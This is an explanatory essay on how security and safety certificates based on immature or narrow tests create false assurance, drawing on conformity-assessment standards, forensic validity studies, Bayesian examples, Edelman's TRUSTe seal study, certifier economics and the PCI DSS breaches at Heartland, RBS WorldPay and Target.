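# False assurance from security and safety certificates based on immature tests

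## What does a certificate claim, and when is the test behind it immature?

A certificate is a statement by an assessor or an authority that something met stated requirements. The assessor is the person or firm that examines the product or organisation and reports the result. People rely on certificates because they can't test everything themselves. A hospital, for example, can't practically check the wiring of every monitor it buys or the software of every supplier. False assurance is the amount by which a reader's confidence, after seeing a certificate, exceeds what the evidence warrants. It matters in security and safety because a weakness can stay hidden until somebody exploits it or gets hurt.

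A hypothetical company makes an electronic door lock that staff open with their phones. It wants to sell the lock to hospitals, so it sends it to a laboratory for testing against a published standard for wireless locks. The standard lists attacks on the radio link between phone and lock, and the lock withstands every one in the laboratory's tests. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate, and a hospital buys four hundred locks. Eight months later, a thief opens the hospital's drug store with a digital key he got from the company's website. The site's password-reset page issues a new key to anyone who supplies an employee's email address. The standard had no requirements for the website, so nobody tested it.

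Nobody in this story lied, and the laboratory made no mistake.

### From standard to reader

Most of the terms for the steps between the standard and the hospital come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by two international standards bodies. It defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a need or expectation that somebody has stated. The process therefore starts with whoever writes the standard. A laboratory then tests the product, determining some of its characteristics by a set procedure. A reviewer considers whether the testing was suitable and adequate, someone decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the product met the requirements, and a body issues a statement to that effect.

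The glossary term for a maker's statement about its own product is "declaration". Certification, in the strict sense, is a statement from a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. Many documents that readers treat as certificates don't meet this definition, including an auditor's attestation report, a regulator's clearance to sell and a listing in a directory of approved products.

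Another body may accredit the laboratory, vouching for its competence and impartiality. Breitenberg (1997) explained in *The ABC's of the U.S. Conformity Assessment System* that an accredited laboratory can perform particular tests correctly, but this does not guarantee that it did so on a given day. A laboratory accredited to test concrete offers no assurance about its tests of anything else.

The certificate at the end of the chain is a statement that the product met the standard's written requirements. Compliance may or may not make the product secure. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

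### Four claims that readers run together

A hospital manager who looks at the lock's certificate could come away believing any of these:

- The lock met the requirements.
- The requirements were the right ones.
- The lock was secure when the laboratory tested it.
- The lock is secure now.

The certification body asserted only that the lock met the requirements. The hospital needed the lock to be secure now, and each step in inferring that from the certification body's claim requires evidence that the certificate doesn't supply.

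Careful testing cannot show whether the standard's requirements were right. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) makes this point in reply to a proposal to count a mathematical proof that code matches its specification as certification. Such a proof is the strongest possible evidence that the code meets the specification. But people can only argue, not prove, that the specification fits the world, and the program may still be unsafe because the specification was itself unsafe or left out the hardware, the operators or the surroundings.

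The same paper distinguishes two readings of a certificate. The "vindicative" reading covers what the assessors did and found, and the "indicative" reading covers what outsiders infer. For example, a company gets a certificate for ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, when an assessor compares its processes and documents with the standard and finds that they conform. Outsiders infer that the company is mature and trustworthy, which is presumably why companies advertise the certificate. Some inference of this kind is reasonable, since a firm that can organise itself for an audit is probably better organised than one that can't, but how much better is an empirical question.

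Meeting even good requirements doesn't show that the lock was secure on the day of the test. Rushby (2006), in *Can Certification Be Made More Scientific?*, describes certification as a judgement that a system is adequately safe or secure for a given application in a given environment. To judge that harm is absent, the assessor has to know what could go wrong and how, and there is no natural limit to what might be relevant. Assessors deal with this by making assumptions about how the system will be used. Passenger aircraft certification, for example, assumes that nobody will fly aerobatics, although Rushby notes that a test pilot rolled a Boeing jet at an air show in 1955. The aircraft survived, but certification gave no grounds for expecting it to. The problem is worse in security, because attackers look for the very uses that the assessor assumed would not happen.

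A certified lock can become insecure after the test if the maker updates its software, the hospital changes its network, or a researcher publishes an attack that didn't exist when the laboratory planned its tests. In the last two cases, the lock itself hasn't changed. The usual remedy is surveillance, which means repeating assessment activities to keep a certificate valid. The issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product stops meeting the requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) notes that some certification programmes treat surveillance as optional. When surveillance does happen, it usually repeats the original test, which for the lock would mean testing the radio link again.

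### Scope, reliability, validity and error rates

A certificate's scope is the version, configuration, systems, period and properties that the assessment covered. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element won't provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however well the laboratory tests the cord.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated tests, or different assessors, give the same result for the same thing. Breitenberg imagines two sets of three weighings of a product whose true weight is 5.0 kg. The first set reads 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 kg, and the second reads 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 kg. Both average 5.0 kg, but a buyer who sees only one reading should trust the scale behind the first set more. Specialists distinguish repeatability, which is agreement within one laboratory, from reproducibility, which is agreement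 between laboratories. Reproducibility is especially important in a scheme that lets makers choose among several laboratories, because without it a maker can try different laboratories until one passes the product.

Validity is how closely a test result tracks the real-world property that the certificate's readers care about. A written exam for lifeguards would be perfectly reliable if every examiner gave the same paper the same mark, but it still wouldn't show who can swim.

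A pass-or-fail test has two error rates, which are how often it passes bad items and how often it fails good ones. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, gives the example of a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 g and 1,000.5 g under a standard 1 kg weight. Every measurement has some uncertainty, so an inspector will occasionally pass a scale that is truly just outside those limits and fail one that is just inside. The guide calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. An inspector can reduce either risk by accepting more of the other. For example, passing only scales that read between 999.7 g and 1,000.3 g lets through fewer bad scales but rejects more good ones.

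The guide also distinguishes the chance that a bad item will pass from the chance that a particular item that passed is bad. Readers of certificates usually want the second figure, and calculating it from the first requires knowing how common bad items are.

All this works for scales because they meet the guide's assumptions of a single measurable quantity, an essentially unique true value, stated limits and a known spread of measurement error. Security is not that kind of quantity, and Bender and colleagues regard the shortage of good software metrics as one of the main obstacles to certifying software.

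A false pass is a pass given to something that lacks the property the test is meant to detect. The lock's pass was correct as a result for the radio link, but it was false if the certification body offered the test as a check on whether intruders can open the lock. If a scheme doesn't specify the property it tests for, its error rate can't be measured.

### When a test is immature

A test is immature when nobody has established its validity, reliability or error rates for the way people use it. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), gives a thorough account of how to establish them in criminal forensics. PCAST calls a method foundationally valid when empirical studies by more than one group show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that have been measured and suit the intended use. If a method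 depends on an examiner's judgement, researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box, giving many examiners many samples and counting the wrong answers. According to PCAST, experience, standard protocols, and certification or accreditation programmes can't replace these studies, so a laboratory's accreditation is no evidence that its test works.

A test can be in use for a long time and still be immature. Investigators compared fingerprints for more than a century, with a reputation for infallibility, before researchers properly studied the error rate. PCAST then judged the method valid, but with a substantial false-positive rate. Bitemark comparison did much worse, with false-positive rates typically above ten percent in the few studies available, and examiners couldn't agree on whether an injury was a human bite at all. Fingerprint comparison is thus a mature test with a known weakness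 that a court can allow for. An immature test might turn out to be excellent, but its users have no way to tell.

For software, the unmeasured part can be large, as Rushby's arithmetic for airliners shows. Suppose a fleet flies ten million hours in its lifetime, and ten subsystems each have ten ways of causing a catastrophe. To expect no more than about one catastrophe in that time, engineers have to hold each of the hundred failure conditions to one in a billion per hour. He estimates that statistically valid testing supports a failure probability of about one in ten thousand at best. Assessors fill the gap with evidence about how the developers worked, such as coding rules, design practices and reviews. Rushby summed up this attitude as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He saw no evidence that many of these practices were effective, and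 some evidence to the contrary.

Aviation has a long accident record, which is evidence about whether its methods are good enough. By Rushby's figures, big jets averaged two fatal accidents per million hours in 1960 and half of one by 1980. Rushby accepts that certification against a standard works well in fields that are stable or change slowly, because the standard can incorporate lessons from past failures. It works less well where problems and methods are new, because there are few past failures to learn from, and attackers can create new problems even in an old field.

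The words "for the use that people make of it" matter because a technique can be mature for one use and immature for another. PCAST found DNA analysis valid for a sample from one person or a simple mixture of two. The laboratory work is much the same for complex mixtures of several people's DNA, but examiners had to interpret the results by judgement, and PCAST found that this use had not been shown to be valid. Studies did support using some computer programs to interpret three-person mixtures, provided the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA.

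A mature test can also go wrong when used for its proper purpose. Laboratories mix up or contaminate DNA samples, which is why PCAST asks separately whether the examiner applied the method reliably in the particular case. Readers can also misinterpret the results of a test that was done correctly. Calibration, the checking of an instrument against a reference, is among the most mature kinds of testing, yet *Quantification of Misunderstanding* (Flego, Pavlović and Prugovečki, 2020) reports that people often interpret calibration certificates too rigorously and can draw false conclusions from them.

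### False assurance, fraud, error and bad luck

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They see it in daily safety work as well as in hindsight after accidents. If the hospital manager is 95 percent sure that the locks are secure, and the evidence supports 70 percent, the false assurance is 25 percentage points, whether or not a thief ever comes.

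The laboratory in the story tested the lock honestly and competently, so the manager needed a better standard, or needed to know how little the existing one covered. The manager would also have had false assurance if the laboratory had committed fraud by inventing results for tests it never ran, or had made an assessor error by testing carelessly and missing a flaw in the radio link. Penalties address fraud, and training and cross-checks address assessor error, but these remedies don't fix an inadequate standard.

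Ordinary residual risk also differs from false assurance. Suppose a well-studied test passes one bad lock in every hundred, the manager knows this and allows for it, and the hospital happens to get the bad lock. The hospital suffers a loss, but there was no false assurance because the manager's confidence matched the evidence. Neither a breach after certification nor a long run without one therefore proves whether anyone's confidence was justified.

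### Buyers, regulators and courts

Buyers decide whether to sign the contract, and often whether to skip their own tests. Some make independent testing a condition of sale. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe this practice alongside testing that regulators mandate. A buyer wants to know whether a particular lock will hold in a particular building against the people likely to try it.

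Regulators decide whether a whole class of products may be sold, or whether a company may operate. They often do this by writing a voluntary standard into a regulation, which Breitenberg observes in effect makes the standard mandatory. Any gap in the standard then affects every product the regulation covers. Regulators can guard against such gaps by using other measures alongside testing. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products, but according to Carnahan and Phelps it also uses civil and criminal penalties, market and import checks, and recalls.

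Courts usually consider a certificate only after something has gone wrong. A judge may have to decide whether a jury should hear the test result. The US federal rules of evidence require an expert to have used reliable principles and methods and to have applied them reliably to the facts, and PCAST matched its two kinds of validity to those two requirements. In a claim for damages, the court may instead have to decide whether the maker or the hospital took reasonable care. Compliance can be fair evidence of care even when it is poor evidence of security. The lock's maker, for example, did send its product to an independent laboratory, but the laboratory did not look at the website.

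## How much should a certificate change what its reader believes?

Suppose a company is choosing a software vendor in a market where half the vendors are secure. Before looking at any certificates, it should be 50 percent confident that a vendor picked at random is secure. Now suppose that 95 percent of secure vendors pass the test for a certificate. The company also needs to know how often insecure vendors pass, because a pass is evidence of security only to the extent that secure vendors pass more often than insecure ones.

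Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts a number on this:

P(secure | pass) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of vendors that are secure, s is the share of secure vendors that pass, and f is the share of insecure vendors that pass. The formula is easier to follow with a thousand vendors. Five hundred are secure, and 475 of those pass. What happens to the other five hundred depends on the test:

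| Share of insecure vendors that the test fails | Secure vendors that pass | Insecure vendors that pass | Chance that a vendor with a pass is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 70% | 475 | 150 | 76% |
| 25% | 475 | 375 | 56% |

The certificate could look the same in all three cases. If the company assumes that the test fails 95 percent of insecure vendors when it fails only 25 percent, the company will be 95 percent confident that the vendor is secure when it should be 56 percent confident, a false assurance of 39 percentage points.

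The hospital's door lock is a more extreme case. A maker with a badly built website was as likely to pass the radio test as a maker with a good one, so the certificate should not have changed how worried the hospital was about the website.

How confident a buyer should be after a vendor passes also depends on the share of vendors in the market that are secure. With the test that fails 70 percent of insecure vendors, a pass warrants 26 percent confidence that the vendor is secure if only one vendor in ten is. If nine in ten are secure, a pass warrants 97 percent confidence, but the buyer should have been 90 percent confident before seeing the result.

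### Tests with unknown error rates

Buyers rarely know how many bad products a test catches, although researchers have measured this for payment-card scanners. When nobody has validated a test, the buyer has to assign probabilities to several possible error rates. Suppose the buyer thinks the test is equally likely to fail 70 percent or 25 percent of insecure vendors. On average, insecure vendors then pass 52.5 percent of the time, and a pass warrants about 64 percent confidence that a vendor is secure. If the buyer knew which failure rate was correct, a pass would warrant 76 percent confidence at the higher rate and 56 percent at the lower. The 64 percent figure is slightly below the midpoint of these two because lenient tests pass more vendors, which makes a pass weak evidence that the test is lenient.

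The equal odds are a guess, and the 64 percent is only as reliable as that guess. But a buyer who trusts the certificate instead is acting as if the test were excellent, which is a much more optimistic guess.

More certificates help less than they seem to. If two tests each fail 70 percent of insecure vendors and miss the rest for unrelated reasons, only 9 percent of insecure vendors will pass both, and two passes warrant 91 percent confidence. If instead two laboratories run the same test, and every insecure vendor that passes the first also passes the second, the second pass adds nothing and the buyer's confidence should stay at 76 percent. Real cases usually fall in between. A second laboratory can catch the first one's carelessness, but not a flaw that the standard doesn't require either of them to look for. A buyer who sees several certificates should therefore ask what kind of insecure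 vendor would pass the first test and fail the second.

### Who applies for a certificate

Vendors choose whether to apply for a certificate, although the discussion so far has assumed that they all take the test. The vendors least deserving of a certificate may be especially keen to apply.

Suppose that most secure vendors already have good reputations, so only 20 percent of them apply, while 60 percent of insecure vendors do. With the test that fails 70 percent of insecure vendors, 19 percent of secure vendors and 18 percent of insecure ones get a certificate. A certificate now warrants 51 percent confidence that a vendor is secure, instead of 76 percent, although the laboratory's work is as good as before. With the test that fails only 25 percent of insecure vendors, 30 percent of certified vendors are secure, and a buyer would do better to pick a vendor at random.

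Economists call this adverse selection. Selection can also work in the buyer's favour. If insecure vendors expect to fail and applying is expensive, they will not apply, and a certificate will be stronger evidence of security than the test alone would provide.

### Edelman's study of TRUSTe seals

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay both had one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether seeing the seal should make a visitor trust a site more. By Bayes' rule, it should only if certified sites were trustworthy more often than uncertified ones.

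He studied more than 500,000 sites, the most visited on the web according to a large US internet provider. He measured their true quality with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware, among other checks.

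SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy (5.4 percent), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without the seal (2.5 percent). Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. On seeing the seal, a visitor who knew this should have lowered their confidence that the site was trustworthy from about 97.5 percent to 94.6 percent.

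Certified sites might differ from the rest in other ways, so Edelman ran probit regressions, which estimate how various factors shift the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. A negative coefficient on the seal means that certified sites were less likely to be trustworthy. The coefficient was −0.356 with no controls, −0.302 when he controlled for traffic, and −0.276 when he also controlled for whether the address ended in .com or .org.

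A harder problem is that SiteAdvisor can only catch a site sending spam if the site collects email addresses, and sites that collect personal data are also likely customers for a privacy seal. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The coefficient shrank to −0.187 but was still significant at the 5 percent level. This comparison is the most relevant to somebody about to fill in a form, but it is also his weakest result against TRUSTe.

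BBBOnline's privacy seal, a rival to TRUSTe's, did better. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of its 287 sites (1 percent) untrustworthy. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles consumer complaints, and have a satisfactory complaints record, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements about their practices. Edelman concluded that BBBOnline's seal had some positive value. The evidence for this is thin, because at the ordinary rate of 2.5 percent, 287 sites would include about seven bad ones, so the result rests on a difference of four sites. None of the BBBOnline coefficients was statistically significant. Edelman wrote that the result held when he controlled for site complexity, but the coefficient in that regression was negative, at −0.439. The stricter review was also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog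 of applicants, and later closed the programme to new ones.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe rejected the study when Edelman released a draft. In its blog post *TRUSTe Certifications and Online Trust* (2006), it said that on average 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not "an authority on privacy".

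The 12 percent figure doesn't help much, because it doesn't show how many untrustworthy applicants TRUSTe let through. The point about changes is better, because if TRUSTe attracted bad sites and made them somewhat less bad, its members could still be worse than average while the programme did some good. Edelman's comparison can't rule this out. However, Edelman (2006) noted in an earlier draft that TRUSTe did not report what the changes were, even in general terms, so nobody outside TRUSTe could judge their value.

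TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had singled out. It said that two had left the programme, it had listed a third by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed sites had held its seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. In one test, signing up at Maxmoolah, a "free gift" site, led to 485 emails a week.

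Much of this dispute comes from the two organisations measuring different things. TRUSTe's seal required a site to disclose how it collected and used personal information, and to take part in a complaints process. It didn't limit how many emails a site sent or restrict adware in its downloads, whereas SiteAdvisor marked sites down for heavy email and for adware. Edelman acknowledged the mismatch, but argued that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good business practice, so SiteAdvisor's ratings are closer to what they care about. That seems right, but while his study is evidence about the seal's validity for visitors' purposes, it can't show how accurately TRUSTe applied its own rules.

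Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in the paper and on his website. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company, and a study that treated its ratings as the truth was good publicity. This tie is a reason to replicate the study with somebody else's ratings, although counting emails and scanning for spyware leaves less room for bias than expert opinion does.

The US Federal Trade Commission later raised a separate doubt about TRUSTe, alleging that it had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 (FTC, 2015). TRUSTe paid $200,000 and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), settled without admitting wrongdoing. Most of that period came after Edelman collected his data, so the alleged lapses don't explain his result.

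### Certifiers whose customers are the firms they certify

TRUSTe earned a fee of up to $7,999 a year when it certified a site.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose worth to their owners is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Only the owner knows a car's quality. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract this.

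A certifier could fix the problem by revealing each car's quality, but that may not be its most profitable option. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, work through an extreme version in which the certificate contains no information. Suppose products are worth between $0 and $100, with an average of $50, and the certifier charges just under $50 for a certificate that anyone can buy. Buyers assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. Nearly every seller therefore buys one, certified products sell for $50, and the certifier keeps nearly all of that money.

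The buyers in this example know that a certified product is only average, and they pay accordingly. The model shows how a worthless certificate can be profitable, but false assurance also requires readers who overestimate the certificate.

Edelman modelled such readers. In the model, experienced visitors ignore the seal, but naive ones are more likely to buy when they see it. A site should then pay for a seal if the extra profit from naive visitors exceeds the fee, whether or not the site deserves the seal. For example, if a fifth of a site's 100,000 annual visitors are naive, and the seal persuades an extra 2 percent of that fifth to make a purchase that earns the site $10, the seal is worth $4,000 a year.

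In Edelman's other model, visitors learn slowly, so a certifier can build a reputation with good members and then profit by admitting worse ones before visitors notice. The model predicts that members' quality will fall over time, and TRUSTe's membership fits that prediction. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were sites that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.77 percent in January 2000 and 3.41 percent in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites' behaviour had stayed the same.

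Credit ratings raise the same problem, because bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) presents a model in which agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value, or when a damaged reputation costs the agency less.

Economists disagree about whether competition between certifiers would help. Lizzeri found that it can lead to full disclosure, but the later version of *The Credit Ratings Game* found that it makes it easier for issuers to shop around and publish only the most favourable ratings. In the vendor example, an insecure vendor with a 30 percent chance of passing at each of three laboratories has a 66 percent chance of passing at least once, if the laboratories' errors are independent. If vendors can hide their failures, a pass warrants only 60 percent confidence instead of 76 percent.

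Bond ratings provide some real-world evidence on whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P switched, after which S&P's rose to match. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

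Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, even though this looks like inflation. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the agencies charging issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, perhaps because issuers gave them private information. Ratings could be both inflated and more informative, since an agency can learn more from its customers and also rate them more generously. Researchers can check ratings against defaults, but few security certificates have an equally clear outcome, so inflation would be harder to detect. Researchers have also tested the effect of payment directly, in a field experiment with auditors.

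Payment may also affect how good the tests become. Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier will get sellers to reveal everything they know, but will hold back on tests that produce new information, even if testing costs it nothing. Sellers who are confident in their product gain the most from a revealing test. If the certifier offers such a test to less confident sellers, the confident ones will be tempted to take the same deal, and the certifier has to leave them more profit to keep them from switching. This is only a model, but it suggests that a certifier with an immature test might have little financial reason to improve it.

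### Care after a pass

A certificate can also change how the certified firm behaves. Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *A monopolistic market for certification*, point out that producers' incentive to provide quality depends on how much information buyers get. If buyers learn only that a firm passed, a firm well above the standard earns nothing extra for it and could save money by lowering quality until it barely passes.

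The firm's managers also read the certificate, and it may give them false assurance about their own systems. Suppose they are deciding whether to pay for an extra security review. If a pass justifies 56 percent confidence that the firm is secure, there is a 44 percent chance that the review has something to find. Managers who are 95 percent confident will put that chance at 5 percent, and may well cancel a review that was worth paying for.

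The closest measurements of this come from hospitals. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, tracked 27 measures at a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi for a year before its accreditation survey and three years after. Before the survey, 74 percent of the measures were significantly improving. After it, the trend worsened significantly for 48 percent and improved for 4 percent. Three years later, performance was still about 90 percent, 20 percentage points higher than at the start.

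Some of the worsening trends were inevitable. The share of completed pain reassessments, for example, had been rising by about seven percentage points a month, which couldn't continue for long. The immediate drops after the survey are better evidence that staff relaxed. These were significant for 26 percent of the measures, against 7 percent that jumped upwards. But the study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, and many of the measures tracked whether staff had completed forms.

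*Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of the same accreditation scheme. Only four used this kind of time-series design, and three of those came from the same research group, which calls the drop the "post-accreditation slump". These studies give some support to the idea that care slips once the inspectors leave, but they don't show that accreditation left a hospital less careful than it would have been without it. The Abu Dhabi hospital remained well above its starting point. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which used a comparison group, found no improvement from accreditation, but that isn't evidence that accreditation made care worse.

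## Why were card companies breached after passing their security assessments?

In 2008 and 2013, thieves broke into three large US companies that handled card payments, each time within a few months of an assessor passing the company's security. The card networks tended to blame companies for letting their security slip after the assessment, but the assessors may have passed companies that were already insecure. The breaches alone don't show which explanation is right. However, researchers have tested one part of the assessment by ordering commercial scans of a website that they had filled with security flaws.

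### How PCI DSS works

The assessors applied the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. Five card networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) formed the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) to maintain the standard and approve assessors. US federal law doesn't require compliance, but the networks do, through their rules for banks. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, a bank must ensure that the merchants whose payments it handles comply, and Visa can charge the bank a penalty if a merchant doesn't.

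A merchant's size determines how closely it is checked. Under Mastercard's *Site data protection merchant levels*, a merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year needs an annual assessment that ends in a formal report. In an on-site assessment, an assessor from a firm approved by PCI SSC examines network and database settings, checks that software is up to date, and interviews staff. A merchant with between one and six million transactions fills in a self-assessment questionnaire once a year. This is a declaration in the ISO/IEC glossary's terms, because the merchant vouches for itself.

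Many merchants must also have an approved scanning vendor use software to scan their internet-facing systems for known weaknesses at least every three months. PCI SSC's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) defines a pass as a report with no weakness ranked medium or high. A merchant that fails should fix the weaknesses and rescan until it passes. The guide compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a penetration test, in which a person tries to break in, to picking the lock.

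A merchant's claim to be "PCI compliant" can therefore be based on an assessor's visit, or on the merchant's own answers and an automated scan. Visa excuses eligible merchants from verifying their compliance at all if at least 75 percent of their transactions go through chip terminals or certain kinds of encryption, although they still have to comply.

Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* dates the current version, 4.0.1, to June 2024 and notes that 51 requirements, optional best practice since 2022, became part of assessments on 31 March 2025. In PCI SSC's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), the council asked the industry whether the standard needs revising, including to account for AI. Comments closed in July. On 31 August 2026, the council also changed its advice on what on-site assessments must cover. Many merchants and assessors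 had relied on the old advice to leave out some of the standard's requirements, according to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*.

### Heartland, RBS WorldPay and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest US payment processors, passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. Thieves began taking records around June and stole nearly 130 million, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014). In January 2009, Heartland revealed that it had found malicious software in its processing system. PCI DSS exists to protect such systems, so the assessment should have covered it.

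Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, said that the assessor's report was full of "glaring errors" and that the assessors had overlooked one of the company's data centres. Carr had an obvious interest in blaming the assessor, but he also said he didn't think even a correct assessment could have stopped the breach, which is a criticism of the standard more than of the people applying it.

RBS WorldPay, a card processor in Atlanta, passed its PCI DSS assessment in July 2008. That autumn, thieves broke into its computer system and obtained the personal information of 1.5 million prepaid cardholders. Finextra's *Visa pulls Heartland and RBS WorldPay from PCI DSS compliance list* links this data to a raid on cash machines around the world. The Star Tribune reported that the gang made more than 15,000 fraudulent transactions in 12 hours and took more than $9.4 million. PCI DSS applies to prepaid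 card data, so a full assessment should have included the system that held it. WorldPay's general counsel told the Star Tribune that the assessment "might have been a little less than stellar", and that the company did not use the assessor again.

The attack on Target, a retailer, is better documented. An assessor certified it as compliant in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs what happened next from press reports and expert analyses:

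- The attackers had already stolen a login from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor with access to Target's network for billing, probably by emailing it malware.
- They entered Target's network on 12 November.
- By 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills with malware that copied card details from the till's memory, where the details were unencrypted.
- Over two weeks in December, they sent the stolen data to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia.

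They took about 40 million card numbers. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Justice Department got in touch.

The assessment covered only part of this route. Target told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" to be compliant. The tills belonged to that portion, but the contractor's billing system apparently did not. PCI DSS required a second login step for remote access to payment networks, and a former Target manager said the company rarely required this of minor contractors. An assessor can reasonably leave out the billing system if nobody can reach the tills from it, but the attackers did. The committee's staff concluded that Target had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems.

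Target also had software that detected the malware and sent several alerts, but its security team did not act on them. An assessor visiting in September could have checked that Target had this software, but not how staff would respond to an alert in November.

Trustwave assessed all three companies. A former Trustwave assessor told the Star Tribune that he completed about one assessment a week, that he routinely saw errors, and that bonuses for volume could add $30,000 to $50,000 to a $100,000 salary. Most contracts also limit an assessor's liability. These incentives look bad, but the list of breached clients is weak evidence that Trustwave was worse than its competitors. Trustwave was the largest assessor and had done thousands of assessments, most with no known trouble afterwards. The largest firm would probably have the most breached clients even if every firm's work were equally good.

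### "Never compliant when breached"

Visa removed Heartland and WorldPay from its public list of compliant companies after the breaches. This was a serious penalty, because merchants aren't supposed to use a processor that doesn't comply. In March 2009, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, told a conference that Heartland had validated its compliance, and blamed the breach on a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance". The blogger Dissent (2009) noted in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* that Visa had repeatedly said no organisation had been compliant with PCI DSS when it was breached.

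The claim is hard to refute because the card networks decide after the breach whether a company was compliant. Digital Transactions' *Target Passed a PCI Inspection Before Breach* says the networks usually declare the company out of compliance, and remediation, fines and a new certification follow. Target said in government filings that it expected the networks to find it out of compliance too.

An investigator who looks hard enough will probably find something wrong. The version of PCI DSS in force in 2018 had 12 requirements, divided into 79 more detailed items. Suppose a company meets each item on 98 percent of days, and lapses on different items are independent. An investigator arriving on a random day would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one lapse, whether or not anybody had broken in. The lapse may also have nothing to do with the breach. A missing policy document,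 for example, doesn't help a thief.

Visa has a reasonable argument, because companies do drift out of compliance as they add servers, change firewall rules and lose staff. New weaknesses also appear between checks. PCI SSC's scanning guide cites 2023 figures from the security company Qualys, in which attackers exploited a quarter of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day they became public and another half within 19 days. A company that passed its quarterly scan the day before a vulnerability became public could be exposed for almost three months before its next scan. Visa's rules require merchants and processors to be fully compliant at all times, so a company that passes in April and lapses in May has broken them.

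Visa also allows for the possibility that a breached company was compliant. It may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or at the time of the breach. Each such finding would count against the claim that breached companies were not compliant, so the number of waivers would be useful evidence. A better test would be to send the same investigators to a random sample of certified companies that had not been breached. If they found lapses at 80 percent of those companies too, lapses at breached companies would do little to explain the breaches.

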